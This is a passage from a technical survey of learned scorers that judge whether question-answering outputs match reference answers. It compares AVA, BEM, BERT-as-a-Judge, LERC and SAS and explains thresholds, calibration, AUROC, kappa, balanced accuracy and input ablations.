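The idea comes from translation systems, where one Transformer encodes the source sentence and a second uses that encoding as it produces the translation. Vu and Moschitti tried it only on the pair of arrangements that had done best in A1.

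| Design | Input to each encoder | Encoders | Classification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | four features, no encoder | 0 | 0.400 |
| A0 | (q, r); (q, t); (r, t) | 3 | 0.681 |
| A1 | (q, r ∘ t) | 1 | 0.701 |
| A1 | (t, q ∘ r) | 1 | 0.724 |
| A1 | (r, q ∘ t) | 1 | 0.738 |
| A1 | (q, r ∘ t); (t, q ∘ r) | 2 | 0.742 |
| A1 | (r, q ∘ t); (q, r ∘ t) | 2 | 0.744 |
| A1 | (r, q ∘ t); (t, q ∘ r) | 2 | 0.745 |
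| A1 | all three arrangements | 3 | 0.730 |
| A2 | (r, q ∘ t); (t, q ∘ r), two passes | 4 | 0.747 |

Peer attention adds a quarter of a percentage point to the best version of A1 (0.7472 against 0.7447), a gain that could easily be chance. The three versions of A1 with two encoders differ from each other by about as much. Adding a third arrangement lowered the result by more than a point, to 0.730, which is below what one encoder achieved alone and which the designs gave no reason to expect. The 928,653 triples in the test set come from only 281 questions, and Vu and Moschitti give one figure per design.

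Vu and Moschitti offer an example in favour of peer attention. The question asks when the Challenger space shuttle disaster happened. The reference gives 1986, while the candidate is dated 1988 and describes the shuttle Discovery's flight after the accident. AVA scored the candidate 0.080, well under its cut-off of 0.5, and Vu and Moschitti suggest that the word "when" directed the scorer's attention to the dates. But an A1 encoder also has "when" and both dates in a single input, so the example is not evidence that the second pass was needed.

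There is also reason to expect little from the exchange, because both inputs already contain all three texts and each encoder passes on a summary of words the other also has. Peer attention might have helped A0 more, because each of A0's encoders lacks one of the texts. The large gain in the table comes from joining the texts. Going from A0 to the best single arrangement adds almost six points and cuts the number of encoders from three to one. A2 adds another point but needs four RoBERTa-Base encoders, which have about 500 million weights in total, compared with about 125 million for one.

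### What fits into 128 tokens

Vu and Moschitti trained all the Transformer designs in the same way. They started every encoder from RoBERTa-Base and used a learning rate of 0.000001 and a maximum input length of 128 tokens. Training ran for two iterations, and after the first they used classification F1 on the development set to decide when to stop.

In A1 and A2, the three texts and the separators share those 128 tokens. English text takes roughly four tokens for every three words, so there is room for about 95 words. The California triple fits, at around 80 tokens. If its reference were three times as long, it would not fit, and the software would have to cut some of the text.

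A common truncation rule removes tokens from the end of the longer slot. In t, the figure 39.56 comes near the end, so truncation could leave a candidate that stops at "has increased to" and no longer answers the question but is still labelled correct. Such triples add noise to training, and in use the scorer has to guess. The rule would also affect (q, r ∘ t) most, because the candidate sits at the end of much the longer slot, which may be another reason for that arrangement's low score.

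The 128-token limit was reasonable for AVA, whose references and candidates are single sentences, but it would be too short for the long answers of current language models. Candidates in the data for BERT-as-a-Judge can run to 2,048 tokens, and the models were instructed to put the final answer in the last line. Cutting a long candidate at 128 tokens would remove that line, which decides the verdict. The encoder behind BERT-as-a-Judge accepts up to 8,192 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing EuroBERT*.

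### BEM: one sequence with a separator between each text

Later scorers dropped the multiple encoders. For BEM, Bulian and colleagues used a single BERT-Base and solved the problem of the third text by adding another separator. The input is

$$\text{CLS}\quad t\quad \text{SEP}\quad r\quad \text{SEP}\quad q\quad \text{SEP}$$

with the candidate first, then the reference, then the question. For California, the sequence starts with "The resident population of California" and ends with the question. This resembles A1, except that every text now has a clear boundary. BERT was not pretrained on sequences of three texts, so fine-tuning has to teach it what the third position means. The classification layer on top of the CLS vector is the standard one for BERT.

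Training used one pass through the 9,090 examples in batches of 64, or about 142 weight updates. The learning rate was 0.0001, a hundred times AVA's. Bulian and colleagues did not search for better settings, and training took less than five minutes on one Google TPU v2 machine.

The raters could also read the Wikipedia passage, but adding it to BEM's input as a fourth text lowered accuracy on XLNet's answers from 90.7% to 89.5%. In a manual check of 100 examples, only 2 or 3 required a close look at the passage. In the rest, it mostly adds long, irrelevant text, and 9,090 examples may be too few for the network to learn when the passage matters. Leaving it out also lets BEM grade answers from systems that have no passage.

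### BERT-as-a-Judge: the same idea with more data

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues kept the single sequence but changed the encoder and the scale. They started from the smallest version of EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder released in 2025. This version has 210 million parameters. The texts are ordered question, candidate, reference, according to the finished model's download page, artefactory's *BERTJudge*.

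The final layer outputs one number z instead of one per label, and the sigmoid function turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid maps a z of 0 to 0.5, large positive values to near 1 and large negative values to near 0. With two labels, the softmax probability of one label equals the sigmoid of its output minus the other's.

Training minimises the binary cross-entropy between the score p and the label y, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect:

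$$L = -\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

Suppose z is 2 for the California triple. Then p is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The label is 1, so only the first term counts and the loss is −ln p, about 0.13. If the label had been 0, the loss would have been −ln(1 − p), about 2.13. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is p − y. With label 1 it is −0.12, so training raises z slightly. With label 0 it would be 0.88, about seven times as large, and training would lower z. The weights therefore change most when the model is confidently wrong or when an easy example has the wrong label.

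Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained for one pass over about a million triples in batches of 32, or some 31,000 updates, which took about 20 GPU hours. The learning rate rose to 0.00002 over the first 5% of training and then fell steadily. They repeated the training with smaller samples and found that 100,000 triples, or two GPU hours, were enough for multiple-choice and mathematics questions. More data continued to help with questions about a passage. They attribute this to the task often requiring more than matching the candidate against the reference.

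A scorer's accuracy also depends on the format of the answers it was trained on. In the main experiments, the language models had to end each response with the words "Final answer" followed by the answer itself. On free-form answers to questions about a passage, a scorer trained on these formatted answers was 84.3% accurate, while one trained on free-form answers reached 91.6%. The gap was smaller on formatted answers, where the scorer trained on free-form answers reached 85.8% and the one trained on formatted answers reached 89.2%. On formatted answers to multiple-choice questions, the two were almost equally accurate (97.4% and 97.7%). artefactory recommends the scorer trained on free-form answers.

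An example on the download page shows what combining the question, reference and candidate in a single sequence makes possible. The question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris". Two of the candidates begin "I'm hesitating between Paris and London", but the last sentence of one gives Paris as the answer and the last sentence of the other gives London. Both contain "Paris" and have a token F1 of 0.18. To tell them apart, a scorer has to represent which city the last sentence gives as the answer and compare that city with the reference.

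### LERC: predicting a grade

Chen and colleagues had built a scorer with a single sequence two years before BEM. They called it LERC, for Learned Evaluation metric for Reading Comprehension, and trained it on MOCHA's scores from 1 to 5. It is also a BERT-Base, and its input contains the passage, the question, the reference and the candidate. In place of a classification layer it has a regression layer, which predicts the human score y directly from the CLS vector h, and its loss is the squared error:

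$$\hat{y} = W h, \qquad L = (y - \hat{y})^2$$

In one MOCHA example, the question is what feature two doors have. The reference is "soundproofed", and the candidate is a full sentence saying the doors are heavily soundproofed so that nobody can hear what is behind them. The human score is 5 and LERC predicts 4.98, a squared error of 0.0004. In another example, the question is how to describe Sasha, who has poisoned a neighbour's dog. The reference is "mean" and the candidate is "kind". The human score is 1 and LERC predicts 4.32, a squared error of 11. Opposites like these made up 15% of the 40 worst errors that Chen and colleagues examined.

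LERC's developers doubted that MOCHA alone could teach BERT how a passage, question, reference and candidate relate, so they first trained it on four multiple-choice datasets. In this stage, two answer options replace the reference and candidate, and the network predicts whether the first, the second or both are right. The added stage raised the average correlation with human scores on the development sets from 0.726 to 0.755, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. For each dataset, they tested a version of LERC trained without that dataset's scores.

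| Scorer | Starting network | Input texts | Training examples | Passes | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA (A2) | RoBERTa-Base, four copies | q, r, t in two arrangements | 533,659 | 2 | 0.000001 |
| LERC | BERT-Base | passage, q, r, t | up to 31,069 | 3 | 0.00001 to 0.00003 |
| BEM | BERT-Base | t, r, q | 9,090 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | EuroBERT 210M | q, t, r | about 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.00002 |

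LERC and BEM are nearly the same network, so comparing them mainly shows the effect of other factors, such as training data. Bulian and colleagues compared them on BEM's test set, converting each model's scores into verdicts with the cut-off that worked best on their training data (2.52 for LERC). LERC agreed with the raters on 80.7% of the examples, less than both token F1 (82.9%) and BEM (89.8%). BEM had the advantage of training data from the same source as the test set. LERC was trained on different questions, different kinds of wrong answers and a different scale, and this seems to matter more than anything in the architecture.

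### Semantic Answer Similarity and the fault in symmetry

The scorers described so far learn from judgements of answers. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) instead reuses a model that already rates how similar two sentences are. Its measure, SAS, uses a RoBERTa-Large that other developers had fine-tuned on the STS benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs with human similarity scores. SAS takes the reference and the candidate, with a separator between them, and outputs a similarity score. It does not use the question and needs no training on answers.

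Learned scoring solves some of the problems with word overlap. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022), a follow-up study, gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "National Football League" and whose candidate answer is "the NFL". Token F1 is 0 because the answers share no words, but a model pretrained on text containing both names can match them. The study also reports that SAS and BERTScore perform worse on some types of data than on others.

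Risch and colleagues also tested encoding the two answers separately and taking the cosine between their vectors. Storing the reference answers' vectors and reusing them for every system almost halves the running time, but this method was less accurate. On pairs of SQuAD answers with at least one word in common, the correlation with human judgements of similarity was 0.69 for separate encoding, 0.75 for SAS and 0.60 for token F1. On pairs with no common word, the correlations were 0.48, 0.56 and 0, in the same order. This agrees with AVA's experiments, which found that comparing texts inside one encoder works better than comparing them after encoding. The evidence here is weaker, though, because SAS also had the larger network.

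Training on sentence similarity works less well than LERC's training, even with a network of the same size. Chen and colleagues compared LERC with a BERT-Base model fine-tuned on the STS benchmark. The STS model's average correlation with human scores on MOCHA's test sets was 0.676, against 0.751 for LERC. On the 200 hand-written pairs that differ in one respect, it scored the better candidate higher 67% of the time, against 80% for LERC.

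One reason is that similarity has no direction. Risch and colleagues give the example of a question about how many plant species are estimated to live in the Amazon region, with the reference "40,000" and the candidate "tens of thousands". People rated the similarity at 0.50 and SAS gave 0.55, close to the human rating. Under the definition of answer equivalence, however, the candidate should fail because it leaves out information in the reference. If the two answers were swapped, the candidate "40,000" should pass, because it gives everything in the reference and is more precise, and the passage supports it. A scorer that gives both orders the same score therefore gets one of them wrong at any cut-off.

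SAS can give slightly different outputs when the candidate and reference are swapped, because a Transformer encodes the position of each token. But its training labels were the same in both orders, so the order did not help predict them. BEM's labels do depend on which text is the reference. The candidate always comes first and the reference second, so the network can learn to treat a detail missing from the candidate as a fault and an extra detail as a possible improvement. AVA's labels also depend on which text is the reference, because an incorrect answer is never the reference, so the network can learn to treat the reference as correct.

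Bulian and colleagues found that BEM became less accurate when they made it symmetric, so that swapping the reference and candidate did not change the score. Accuracy on the 5,831 test examples fell from 89.7% to 84.6%, which means about 300 more errors, an increase of about 50%. On the smaller development set it fell only 2.4 points, from 89.4% to 87.0%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They do not describe how they made the scorer symmetric. The obvious method is to run it in both orders and average the scores, but this mixes the relevant judgement, whether the candidate can replace the reference, with the reverse. On the test set, BEM is 6.7 points more accurate than token F1 with its best cut-off, while the symmetric version is only 1.6 points more accurate.

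## From a score to a verdict: thresholds, calibration and measures of agreement

An encoder scorer outputs a number, such as 0.88, but a grader has to call the answer correct or incorrect. The usual rule is to accept every candidate whose score reaches a fixed threshold and reject the rest. Raising the threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so it removes false acceptances but adds false rejections.

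Here are ten invented scores. People marked six of the answers right and four wrong.

| Score | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's mark | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Three different thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Answers accepted | False acceptances | False rejections | Accuracy |
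|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 60% |

The scorer's accuracy is the same in every row, but the share of answers it accepts, which is the estimate of the system's accuracy, falls from 80% to 20%. The system's true accuracy is 60%. Only the threshold of 0.5 gives the right estimate, because the number of wrong answers accepted there happens to equal the number of correct answers rejected.

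### What tuning the threshold gains

Bulian and colleagues graded BEM's test set with token F1, BERTScore and BEM, first at a threshold of 0.5 and then at the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the 9,090 training examples. Tuning the threshold raised the accuracy of token F1 from 76.0% to 82.9%, which is about 400 more correct verdicts out of 5,831. It raised BEM's accuracy from 89.7% to 89.8%, or about ten more correct verdicts.

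Token F1 gains so much from a tuned threshold because it measures shared words, and a score of 0.5 need not be the point where right and wrong answers are equally likely. BEM was trained on labels of correct and incorrect, so 0.5 is a natural boundary for its scores. Comparing the two at 0.5 therefore favors BEM, whose lead over token F1 is 13.7 points there but only 6.9 points when both have a tuned threshold.

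Tuning may have changed BEM's results so little because the best threshold was already close to 0.5, or because few answers score between 0.5 and the tuned value. Either way, most of BEM's remaining errors seem to come from the scores themselves, and a developer without labelled examples can leave the threshold at 0.5. The test is a little weak, though, because BEM had trained on the examples used to set its threshold. Stability also doesn't prove quality, since tuning moved BERTScore by only 0.6 points, to a poor 70.9%.

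Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested the threshold of BERT-as-a-Judge more directly by varying it. Accuracy stayed nearly constant over a wide range of thresholds for multiple-choice questions, questions about a passage and mathematics problems. They conclude that the scorer strongly separates right answers from wrong ones and needs no task-specific tuning.

In the invented example, accuracy stayed constant while the share of answers accepted changed greatly. The change can't be as large when accuracy is high. The accepted share differs from the true share of right answers by the false acceptances minus the false rejections, each as a share of all answers, and this difference can't exceed the error rate. The scorer is 97.7% accurate on multiple-choice questions, so the accepted share is off by at most 2.3 percentage points. On questions about a passage, it is 89.2% accurate, so the accepted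 share could be off by as much as 10.8 points.

### Calibration

A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability, but it may not behave like one. A scorer is calibrated if, among the answers that receive a score of p, a share p is right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$$

Of 100 answers that score 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, check this by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the average confidence, and a calibrated model gives a diagonal line. The expected calibration error averages the gaps between the two, weighting each bin by its size. For a scorer with $n_k$ of its n answers in bin k, it is

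$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\,\text{share right}_k - \text{average score}_k\,\big|$$

Suppose 100 answers have an average score of 0.9 and 80 of them are right, while another 100 have an average score of 0.2 and 25 of them are right. The gaps between average score and the fraction right are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error is their average, 0.075.

Most of the image and text classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested had calibration errors of 4% to 10%, and they tended to be overconfident. This is probably because a network that already classifies nearly every training example correctly can still reduce its training loss by making its scores more extreme.

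Their remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output z by a single number T, the temperature, before the sigmoid turns it into a score:

$$p = \sigma(z/T)$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. Developers choose the value that minimises the cross-entropy loss on labelled examples outside the training set. Adjusting this single parameter cut an image classifier's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

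Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found the raw scores of BERT-as-a-Judge reasonably well calibrated, and nearly perfectly calibrated at a temperature of 1.75. At that temperature, the score of an answer with z = 2 falls from 0.88 to 0.76, and that of an answer with z = 4 falls from 0.98 to 0.91. Scaling preserves the order of the answers. It also preserves every verdict at a threshold of 0.5, because z keeps its sign. At a threshold of 0.8, however, the scorer would accept the z = 2 answer before scaling and reject it afterwards.

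Calibration holds only for the labels and the kind of data used to calibrate the score. The labels here came from Nemotron, so a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that Nemotron would accept the answer. Nemotron's verdicts are close to a person's but not identical. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites experiments in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the test data differed from the training data. A developer who grades a new kind of answer therefore can't assume that 1.75 is still the right temperature.

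A change in the share of right answers alone upsets calibration. About 34% of AVA's training triples are positive, against 52% of its test triples. If nothing else differs, the odds that a given answer is right are about twice as high in the test set. An answer with a calibrated score of 0.33 in training would have about an even chance of being right in the test set, so a threshold of 0.5 is too strict.

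The best threshold also depends on the goal. For calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.5 gives the highest accuracy, but *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that the threshold that maximizes classification F1 is half the maximum F1. If the best achievable F1 is 0.80, the threshold is 0.40, and the scorer accepts some answers that are more likely wrong than right. The best achievable F1 depends on the whole test set, so the verdict on one answer can change with the other answers, which is awkward for a grader.

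Good calibration alone does not make a scorer useful. If 60% of answers are right, a scorer that gives every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### AUROC

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The curve plots the share of right answers the scorer accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 when the scores separate the two perfectly and 0.5 when they do no better than chance.

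The ten invented answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right one scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

AUROC covers all thresholds, so it can't show that a particular one is bad. If every right answer scored 0.95 and every wrong one 0.90, the AUROC would be 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would accept them all. A milder form of this problem may have occurred when Gabburo and colleagues tested their scorer on BEM's equivalence data without retraining it. Its AUROC was 0.718, but its accuracy was 57.2%, barely better than rejecting everything. The scores did carry information about equivalence, and a different threshold might have improved the accuracy.

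### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Let x be the scorer's scores and y people's marks on n answers, with bars for averages and s for standard deviations, which measure how widely the numbers spread around their average. Then

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s_x}\right)\left(\frac{y_i-\bar{y}}{s_y}\right)$$

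Subtracting the averages removes any constant difference between the scorer's grades and people's, so r doesn't show whether a scorer is always too harsh or too lenient. *Judge's Verdict* illustrates this with a hypothetical judge that scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do. The correlation between its scores and theirs is 0.95, but its kappa, which measures agreement on the actual grades, is only 0.45.

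*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) uses questions from Japan's national school tests. GPT-4o and human graders both judged several models' answers to open-ended science questions, and the accuracies they gave the models correlated strongly (0.90). But the human graders put GPT-5's accuracy at 75%, while GPT-4o put it at 50%. These figures are rough because there were only ten such questions.

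Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores, and changing the threshold does not affect it. In the results of Bulian and colleagues, tuning the threshold raised the accuracy of token F1 by seven points but left its Spearman correlation at 0.69.

Spearman correlation also depends on the share of right answers. If people's marks are simply right or wrong, π is the share that are right and no two scores are tied, then

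$$\rho = (2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)\sqrt{3\pi(1-\pi)}$$

About 45% of BEM's test examples are equivalent, which makes the square root 0.86. Gabburo and colleagues measured BEM's AUROC on this data as 0.959. The formula then gives 0.918 × 0.86, or 0.79, which matches the Spearman correlation Bulian and colleagues report. Even a perfect scorer could reach only 0.86 on this data. If 95% of the answers were right, a scorer that separated right from wrong answers as well as BEM does would have a correlation of 0.35.

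### Cohen's kappa and balanced accuracy

The remaining measures use verdicts instead of scores, and developers can calculate them from a confusion matrix, which counts each combination of verdict and human mark. This is the matrix for the earlier example of a scorer with 86% accuracy on 100 answers:

| | People marked right | People marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer accepts | 54 | 8 |
| Scorer rejects | 6 | 32 |

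Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own share of acceptances:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

People accept 60% of the answers and the scorer accepts 62%. By chance, both would accept 0.60 × 0.62 = 37.2% and both would reject 0.40 × 0.38 = 15.2%, so the expected chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.524. The observed agreement is 0.86, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.524)/(1 − 0.524), or 0.71.

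Kappa does not distinguish false acceptances from false rejections. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it can also fall sharply when one category dominates, sometimes below zero. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning, calls this the kappa paradox. In the Japanese benchmark, two people judging GPT-5's open-ended mathematics answers agreed on 70% of them, but their kappa was 0.00. This can happen if one rater accepts every answer and the other accepts 70%, because chance agreement is then also 70%.

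The gap between raw agreement and kappa varies so much that kappas from different test sets are hard to compare. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges of which of two responses was better. On average, kappa was 10 points lower than raw agreement on one benchmark and 39 points lower on another. Part of the gap may come from ties, which their agreement figures exclude.

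Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend measures that do not change with the share of right answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of right answers that the scorer accepts (its sensitivity) and the share of wrong answers that it rejects (its specificity). In the matrix these are 54/60 = 90% and 32/40 = 80%, so balanced accuracy is 85%. Youden's J contains the same information on a scale where 0 is chance:

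$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Here J is 0.70. Collot and colleagues favour J because the difference a judge measures between two systems equals the true difference multiplied by J, if the judge's error rates are the same for both systems. In 100,000 simulated cases, they used several measures to choose one of three judges for ranking models. They chose the best judge 75% of the time with balanced accuracy, 68% with ordinary accuracy and 62% with classification F1.

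Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the true positive and true negative rates, so it doesn't show which of them is low. When one class is much larger than the other, a scorer with higher balanced accuracy may make more errors in total than one with lower balanced accuracy.

### Two cases of class balance

Gabburo and colleagues compared their scorer, SQuArE, with Falcon-40B, a general language model, on WikiQA, a set of questions with answers from Wikipedia. Falcon-40B had higher accuracy (96.3% against 91.9%), but its AUROC was 0.499, no better than chance, while SQuArE's was 0.851.

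The two Falcon figures are consistent if nearly all the answers belonged to one class and Falcon-40B assigned almost all of them to that class. If the AUROC comes from yes-or-no verdicts, it equals balanced accuracy, so sensitivity and specificity add up to 0.998. Accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so one of them must be at least 96.3% and the other at most 3.5%. Falcon-40B would then have misjudged nearly every answer in the smaller class.

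AVA's test set is almost evenly balanced, but classification F1 creates a different problem. The set has 479,028 positive and 449,625 negative triples. Vu and Moschitti do not report what a scorer would achieve by answering "correct" every time, but it follows from these counts. Recall is 1, because the scorer accepts every right answer. Precision is the share of positives, 479,028/928,653, or 0.516. The harmonic mean is

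$$\frac{2 \times 0.516 \times 1}{0.516 + 1} \approx 0.681$$

AVA's best design reached an F1 of 0.747, but a scorer could get 0.681 without reading the answers, by setting its threshold to zero and accepting all of them. Accepting half of them at random would give only 0.508. Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier with no information maximizes its expected F1 by calling everything positive, whatever the true share of positives.

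The 0.066 lead over that baseline may be small or large in practice, because very different scorers can have a classification F1 of 0.747 on this test set. The table includes the two extremes.

| Scorer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Classification F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0.681 | 52% |
| Never rejects a right answer | 100% | 72% | 0.747 | 65% |
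| Never accepts a wrong answer | 60% | 0% | 0.747 | 79% |

AVA's accuracy could therefore lie anywhere between 65% and 79%, and its J between 0.28 and 0.60. At the lower end of these ranges, AVA would accept nearly three-quarters of wrong answers. Precision and recall would determine both values, but Vu and Moschitti report only the F1 for each design.

### What to report about a scorer

A scorer's developers should publish at least the confusion matrix, the share of correct answers in the test set, and the threshold, with an account of how they chose it. Readers can calculate accuracy, classification F1, kappa and J from the four counts in the matrix. They can also calculate the share of correct answers, but developers should state it separately because readers need to compare it with the share they expect from their own system. Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold on labelled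 examples outside the test set, since fitting it to the test answers makes the scorer look better than it is.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also recommends reporting the number of labelled examples and confidence intervals. A sensitivity of 90% measured on 60 right answers has a margin of error of about 8 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from human-marked answers, because the raw share of accepted answers is generally a biased estimate of a system's accuracy. Computing AUROC and calibration requires the individual scores, which developers can release with the human marks.

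## What the question and the reference each contribute

A scorer that receives three texts may learn to rely on only two of them. Researchers can check this with an ablation, in which they train another version without one of the texts and compare the two on the same test data.

| Scorer and test data | Measure | r and t | q and t | q, r and t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA (A0 designs) | classification F1 | 0.625 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
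| Single-reference baseline, WQA | accuracy | 73.4% | 79.0% | 80.9% |
| Single-reference baseline, WikiQA | accuracy | 70.1% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| Single-reference baseline, TREC-QA | accuracy | 91.1% | 88.5% | 90.6% |
| BEM, XLNet's answers | accuracy | 89.3% | – | 90.7% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge, multiple choice | accuracy | 97.3% | – | 97.7% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge, questions about a passage | accuracy | 84.2% | – | 89.2% |
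| BERT-as-a-Judge, mathematics | accuracy | 93.9% | – | 93.9% |
| LERC without its added training stage | correlation | 0.742 | – | 0.723 |

Gabburo and colleagues trained the single-reference baseline on the larger WQA and tested it on WikiQA and TREC-QA without further training. The accuracies for BERT-as-a-Judge measure agreement with Nemotron's labels, not with human labels.

### When a scorer can do without the question

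Removing the question does not reduce the judge's accuracy in mathematics and has almost no effect on multiple choice. If the reference is 42, the judge can check whether a candidate's final answer is 42 without seeing the problem. For questions about a passage, the reference is often a phrase that makes full sense only next to the question, as in the case of the retiring teachers. On these questions, the error rate of BERT-as-a-Judge rises from 10.8% to 15.8%. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues still see a use for the version without the question, because it runs faster and can grade text answers to questions that contain images.

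BEM loses 1.4 points when the question is removed, which amounts to a few dozen verdicts on XLNet's answers. Most SQuAD references are names, dates and short phrases that can be compared without knowing the question.

The question matters much more when references are whole sentences, because they contain facts that nobody asked for. The reference for California's population also mentions that Texas has 28 million people. A candidate about the population of Texas would agree with that reference, and a scorer without the question could not identify it as irrelevant. On WQA, where references are sentences like this one, removing the question lowers performance by 7.5 points.

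AVA's figures are consistent with this, and Vu and Moschitti conclude that the question is essential for learning the right kind of similarity. A version given only the question and the reference, without the candidate, scored just 0.070. But a scorer that accepted every candidate would score at least as high as any of the three results in the table, so the WQA accuracies are better evidence.

TREC-QA questions ask for single facts, so the reference provides most of the information needed to judge an answer. Removing the question slightly raises accuracy on this dataset but lowers AUROC from 0.972 to 0.913.

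An ablation measures how much a scorer has learned to use an input, which may be less than the input could contribute. Adding the question to LERC lowered its correlation with human scores. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the input, which makes it hard to learn from human scores alone. With the extra training stage on multiple-choice questions, the version with every input reached 0.755 and outperformed the one that saw only r and t. As a check on their data, they also trained LERC on the candidate alone. The correlation was 0.093, so the candidates' wording is a very weak guide to their scores.

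### Why the passage did not help

Adding the source passage to BEM's input lowered its accuracy back to about the level it reached with the two answers alone. Bulian and colleagues suggest three reasons: the passage is long, it matters in too few training examples, and those examples are harder for people too, so their labels may be less consistent.

LERC gained almost nothing from the passage (0.723 without it, 0.726 with it). Chen and colleagues suspect that even the version given the passage learned to ignore it, because few candidates in MOCHA required it. When a candidate does require the passage, LERC's score can be far off. In one example, the question is whom the children rescue from a trap, the reference is "Pablo", and the candidate describes the boy without naming him. People gave the candidate 4.6 out of 5, while LERC gave it 1.0. Failures to use the passage made up 22.5% of the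 40 worst errors that Chen and colleagues examined.

### What remains without the reference

In AVA and on WQA, a scorer without the reference does better than one without the question, even though it has nothing to compare the candidate with. On WQA, adding the reference to the question and candidate cuts the error rate from 21.0% to 19.1%, or about one error in eleven. Adding the question to the reference and candidate removes more than one error in four.

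Vu and Moschitti explain that a model that takes q and t as input is as powerful as a question-answering system. It performs the same task as the ranking models in answer sentence selection. It can use the form of the sentence (a "when" question needs a date) and any facts the encoder learned in pretraining.

In AVA-style data the labels depend only on q and t, which also favours this version. Training does not penalise a scorer for ignoring r as long as it predicts the labels well.

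How much the reference adds depends on the questions. It raises AUROC only from 0.804 to 0.805 on WikiQA, but from 0.927 to 0.972 on TREC-QA. It also helps on a private Amazon dataset of questions that users asked a voice assistant, where accuracy was 1.9% higher with q and t, and 8.0% higher with q, r and t, than with r and t alone. A wrong answer can also serve as a reference if the input marks it as wrong. Gabburo and colleagues got 80.0% accuracy this way on WQA, halfway between the results with no reference and with a right one.

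Some of AVA's examples show where a reference helps. One question asks for Johnny Appleseed's real name, and the candidate answer correctly gives it as John Chapman. A ranking model given only the question and the candidate scored this answer 0.026. AVA was also given a reference that names John Chapman as the man better known as Johnny Appleseed, and it scored the answer 0.948. Because these are two different models, the reference may not account for the whole difference in scores.

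These results don't show how a scorer with all three inputs produces its score. It may compare t with r, or it may score t on its plausibility as an answer and make little use of r. In ordinary test data the reference is nearly always true, so both methods give the same score whenever the facts the scorer has learned are correct. The scores differ when the facts have changed since pretraining, or when the scorer never learned them. An experiment can distinguish the two methods only if the reference contradicts what the model has learned.

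### Swapping the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, did this with generative judges. They took questions with a known reference r and replaced it with a wrong answer r′. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote two candidates as full sentences: t states the original answer and t′ states the swapped one. For "Who is Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*?", r is "Shere Khan", r′ is "Bing Russell", and t′ is a sentence saying that Mowgli's main enemy is Bing Russell. The judge has to grade against whichever reference it receives, so the four pairings have these correct verdicts:

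| | t (Shere Khan) | t′ (Bing Russell) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference r (Shere Khan) | correct | incorrect |
| Reference r′ (Bing Russell) | incorrect | correct |

Accuracy under each reference is the average over its row, and the measure of interest is the gap between the rows:

$$\text{gap} = \text{ACC}(r) - \text{ACC}(r')$$

A judge that always compares has a gap of zero.

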